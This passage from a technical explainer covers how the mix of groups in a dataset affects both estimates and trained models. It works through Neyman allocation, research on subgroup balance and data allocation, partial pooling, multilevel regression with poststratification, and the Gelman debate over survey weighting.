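In the earlier calculation, doubling the rare examples to 400 raised the effective sample size from 784 to 1,537. Adding 200 common examples instead would have raised it by only 0.3. The benefit of an extra example is inversely proportional to the square of its group's size. Because the common group is 49 times as large, an extra rare example helps about 2,400 times as much as an extra common one.

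Finding the rare cases may be the expensive part. Labelling at random takes about 10,000 new labels to find 200 rare cases, and adding all 10,000 to the training data gives an effective sample size of 1,568, barely higher than adding only the 200. A filter that picks out likely rare cases saves most of that labelling. But if it catches only the obvious ones, the new examples will differ from the rest of the group, and group weights can't correct for that.

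### Neyman's allocation rule

Someone who plans a dataset from scratch can choose the size of each group. Jerzy Neyman published the standard rule for this in 1934. Let P be a group's share of the target population, S the standard deviation of the outcome within it, and n the number of examples from it. Apart from a correction that matters only when the sample is a large part of the population, the variance of a weighted mean, as Chen and colleagues give it, is

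Σ P² × S² / n, summed over the groups.

One more example in a group lowers this by about P²S²/n². If the reduction were larger in one group than in another, moving an example to the first group would lower the total. At the best allocation the reductions are therefore equal, which means that

n is proportional to P × S.

Suppose we want to measure the error rate of the model that errs on 30% of rare cases and 5% of common ones. The standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.22, so the rule gives the rare group 68% of the sample. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is then 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for equal groups and 1.62 for the original mix. A roughly right mix therefore achieves nearly all of the possible reduction in standard error.

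If an example from a group costs c, the reduction in variance per unit of money should be equal across groups, which makes n proportional to P × S / √c. Suppose a common example costs 1, a rare one costs 25, the standard deviations are equal and the budget is 10,000. Buying equal numbers gives 385 of each and an effective sample size of about 770. The rule gives 333 rare examples and 1,667 common ones, with an effective sample size of 1,111.

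Even a well-planned sample may need weights. In the sample with 68% rare cases, each rare example has a weight of 0.74 and each common one 1.55. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, prove more generally that the variance of an estimate of a fixed model's loss is lowest when each group's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its loss. With any other weights, a sample of the same size with a different mix of groups would give an estimate with the same expected value and a lower variance. A large weight on a group with noisy losses is a sign that the sample contains too few of its members.

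### How the mix affects a trained model

Neyman's rule is for estimating an average. For training, Rolf and colleagues assume that the loss in a group with n_g examples, out of n in total, is roughly

a / n_g^p + b / n^q + c,

where a, b and c can differ between groups. The first part shrinks only with the group's own examples, the second shrinks with examples from anywhere, and the third never shrinks. The average loss in the target population is then lowest when each group's number of examples is proportional to (P × a)^(1/(p+1)). With p = 1 and equal values of a, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up 25% of the training set. Neyman's rule would give it 10%, because P enters the variance of an average squared but enters the average loss only once.

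The second part of the formula can make common examples much more useful than the effective sample size implies. One example from Rolf and colleagues is a regression in which the groups share slopes but have separate intercepts. In the earlier example with 50 features, this model has an expected error of about 0.0076 beyond the noise. Adding either 200 rare examples or about 3,600 common ones would lower it to 0.0062, because the common ones also improve the shared slopes. A rare example is therefore worth about 18 common ones in this model, rather than 2,400.

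Rolf and colleagues varied the mix of groups in five datasets while keeping the number of training examples fixed. The overall loss was nearly flat over a wide middle range but rose steeply near the extremes in some datasets, for example when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of a set of animal and vehicle photographs. Importance weighting and group DRO helped most when one group was very scarce, and their advantage shrank as the mix improved. Weighting had little effect on random forests in two datasets, and it increased the loss of a logistic regression that predicted book ratings.

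They also tested whether a pilot sample could set the mix for a larger collection. They fitted the formula to 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy, then chose the mix with the lowest predicted loss for the worse-served genre. On average this did better than equal shares or the population's shares, but the recommendations varied widely between pilots. The ten recommended shares ranged from almost 0 to 4% for a new sample of 5,000 reviews, and from almost 0 to 82% for one of 40,000, so a pilot of this size is a poor guide to a collection eight times as large.

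Extra data can also make a model worse, which the formula does not account for. In a collection of skin-lesion images, the largest source study contributed 7,401 images, all of them benign. Leaving that study out of training raised the model's ranking score on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Groups that need no examples of their own

Some groups gain nothing from a larger share of the training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text classifiers on training sets of constant size in which a group's share ran from 0 to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its training set included any. A skin-lesion model, however, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when trained without any from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the original training data nor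 the model's accuracy on it reliably predicted how much the group would gain.

A better predictor was the distance between the groups in the pretrained network's features, measured among cases with the same label. Alloula and colleagues used total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. They prove that if this distance is at most ε and the features stay fixed, changing the mix of groups in the training data changes a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. A distance of 0.02 therefore limits the change beyond that in overall accuracy to 4 percentage points. Larger distances were correlated with larger benefits from more data in the experiments, but a large distance does not guarantee that more data will help.

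For two large radiology models, this measure correctly predicted that balancing the data by imaging procedure or camera view would help, and doing so raised average group accuracy by two to three points. Balancing by gender or ethnicity had little effect. The check takes almost no effort before data collection starts, but small samples exaggerate the distance. With 200 rare examples, it makes sense to compare the measured distance with the distance between random groups of the same sizes.

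### Many mixes work about as well as balance

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, asked whether a training set needs groups of equal size. Their theoretical model has four groups, formed by a label and one irrelevant attribute, such as a bird's species and its background. They calculated the average accuracy across the groups for 117,649 training mixes. The balanced mix scored 0.921, and a tenth of all the mixes scored at least 0.918.

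In this model, some very uneven mixes give exactly the same best classifier as four equal groups. Suppose land birds on land and water birds on land each make up 45% of the data, and each kind of bird on water makes up 5%. The two kinds of bird are equally common on each background, so the background doesn't help tell them apart and the best classifier ignores it.

Pan and colleagues decide which group to add next by training one model and using its accuracy in each group to estimate how easy it is to predict the label and the attribute from the features. They then calculate which classifier the current mix would produce, and how its average group accuracy would change with the share of one label and with how often the attribute goes with the label in each of the two classes. They adjust the mix slightly in the direction that improves this accuracy fastest, and repeat the calculation.

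The derivation makes strong assumptions. The features follow bell curves with the same spread in every group, and the classifier is the best linear one for the training mix, as if the data were unlimited. The test set has equal groups, and the main analysis covers only two binary attributes. The assumption of unlimited data is the most serious here because it removes the variance that makes small groups a problem. With real data, estimates from a group that makes up 5% of a million images (50,000) vary much less than estimates from one that makes up 5% of a thousand (50).

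The method still did well in experiments with real networks. Following the calculated direction for 15 steps gave a worst-group accuracy 1.4 to 12.2 points higher than moving towards balance, across three starting mixes on each of four datasets. Pan and colleagues chose starting mixes where the theory predicted a large difference, so the usual gain is probably smaller.

In a related test on bird images, the rarest group had 28 of 9,000 training images. Upsampling every group to the size of the largest meant repeating those images about 229 times. The calculated mix repeated them 31 times, made the two labels almost equally common, and gave both labels nearly the same mix of backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.1%. Fewer repeats may explain part of the gain, because the network has less chance to memorise those 28 images.

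Collecting more rare cases works better than giving existing ones more weight when the groups really differ and most of the error comes from noise in the rare group. The new cases have to be typical of the group, correctly labelled, and affordable to collect.

### Partial pooling

Collecting enough data becomes harder with many small groups. Suppose the rare cases come from 20 regions and the aim is a good estimate for each one. Partial pooling moves each region's average towards the overall average, and moves it further when the region's own average is noisier. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, uses the same formula for this as weight smoothing, from the section on trimming. In effect, the overall average counts as σ²/τ² additional examples from the region, where σ² is the variance within regions and τ² the variance between their true averages.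 With σ = 1, τ = 0.3 and an overall average of 1, that is about 11 examples:

| Examples in the region | Own average | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.16 |
| 40 | 1.60 | 1.47 |

If each of the 20 regions has 10 examples, the expected squared error of a region's own average is 0.10, and pooling lowers it to about 0.05. Matching that without pooling would take about 200 more rare examples. If τ were 1, the overall average would carry only as much weight as one example in each region's estimate, and pooling would hardly help. In this example, pooling also does not improve the estimate of the average over all 20 regions, which depends on the same 200 cases either way.

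### Multilevel regression with poststratification

Multilevel regression with poststratification extends partial pooling to groups defined by several characteristics at once:

1. Divide the population into cells, one for each combination of the characteristics that affect who enters the sample.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from those characteristics, with partial pooling for the effects of categories such as states or age groups.
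3. Use it to predict the average outcome in every cell, including cells with no examples.
4. Average the predictions, weighting each cell by its known population count.

Gelman describes earlier work that used this method to estimate opinion in each US state from national polls, with 64 demographic categories in each of 50 states, or 3,200 cells. Weighting cannot produce an estimate for an empty cell, because there is nobody in it to weight. If the three regions in the table held 20%, 50% and 30% of a population, the average would be 1.22 using the pooled estimates and 1.60 using weighting, which would have to leave out the first region.

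### The dispute over survey weights

Gelman opens his paper with the sentence "Survey weighting is a mess." He complains, among other things, that the weights used in practice are seldom the inverse selection probabilities described in textbooks. If a survey interviews one adult per household, someone from a two-adult household should in theory get twice the weight of someone who lives alone. But larger households are easier to reach, and in two 1988 polls the weight needed to match the census was only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as large.

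Gelman also argues that building weights involves arbitrary choices, that it is unclear how to use them for anything more complicated than an average, and that the standard errors of weighted estimates are hard to calculate. In a New York survey, the weighted share of adults in good health rose by 3.4 points between 1999 and 2001, with a standard error of 2.4. An unweighted regression that controlled for the weighting variables gave a rise of 6.6 points, with a standard error of 1.4. Gelman found the weighted figure more believable in this case, but wanted a method that worked for both simple averages and complicated questions.

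Little's *Comment* (2007), one of several replies the journal published with the paper, argues for modelling because it smooths each cell's average outcome, which is uncertain, and leaves the cell's population share, which is known, unchanged. Trimming or merging weights alters the share instead. Little adds that full weighting by cell amounts to a model with every possible interaction, so it is the most prone to the instability that people fear in regression.

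The critics' main objection is to how much a modeller has to know. Pfeffermann's *Comment* (2007) points out that the regression needs every important variable that affected selection or response, and the population count of each cell. Outside analysts often have neither. If the survey office supplies sound weights, a weighted regression can still give a consistent estimate without that information. Pfeffermann expects that many analysts would use weights even with a model they believed to be correct, to protect against mistakes in it.

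In *Comment*, Lohr (2007) defends using a single set of weights in official statistics, one that does not depend on the outcome. With such weights, estimated medical spending for men and for women adds up to the estimate for everyone. Partial pooling implies different weights for each outcome, so the totals may not add up. A statistical office must also be able to defend its method to people who want a particular result, which is harder if the outcome influenced the weights.

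Bell and Cohen (2007), in *Comment*, think either weighting or modelling can work, provided the analyst chooses variables and interactions that predict the outcome. They note that weights work with standard software and spare users from fitting a large model for every new question. Gelman's *Rejoinder* (2007) makes the milder claim that both approaches work reasonably well in practice and that regression also involves many arbitrary choices. As normally used, modelling is also no better than weighting at correcting for people missing from the data who differ from otherwise similar respondents.

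Lohr's argument matters less to someone who trains one model for one outcome, but Pfeffermann's matters more, because few people know how a collection of hospital records or web pages was put together. If a case's group will be unknown when the model is in use, the analyst also has to average the joint model's predictions over the groups the case might belong to, in the target population's proportions, and so still needs the information behind the weights.

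Joint modelling therefore has the clearest advantage over weighting when there are many small groups, their outcomes are broadly similar, their characteristics are recorded and their population counts are known. With only two groups, a separate term for the rare group is simpler.

Analysts can also combine weighting with modelling. Little describes estimators that start from a model's prediction for the whole population and add the weighted average of its errors on the sample. If the model predicts a population average of 0.45 and its weighted errors average 0.04, the estimate is 0.49. In large samples the estimate is right if either the model or the weights are right. Large weights still add noise, but they multiply only the model's errors, which are small if the model predicts well.
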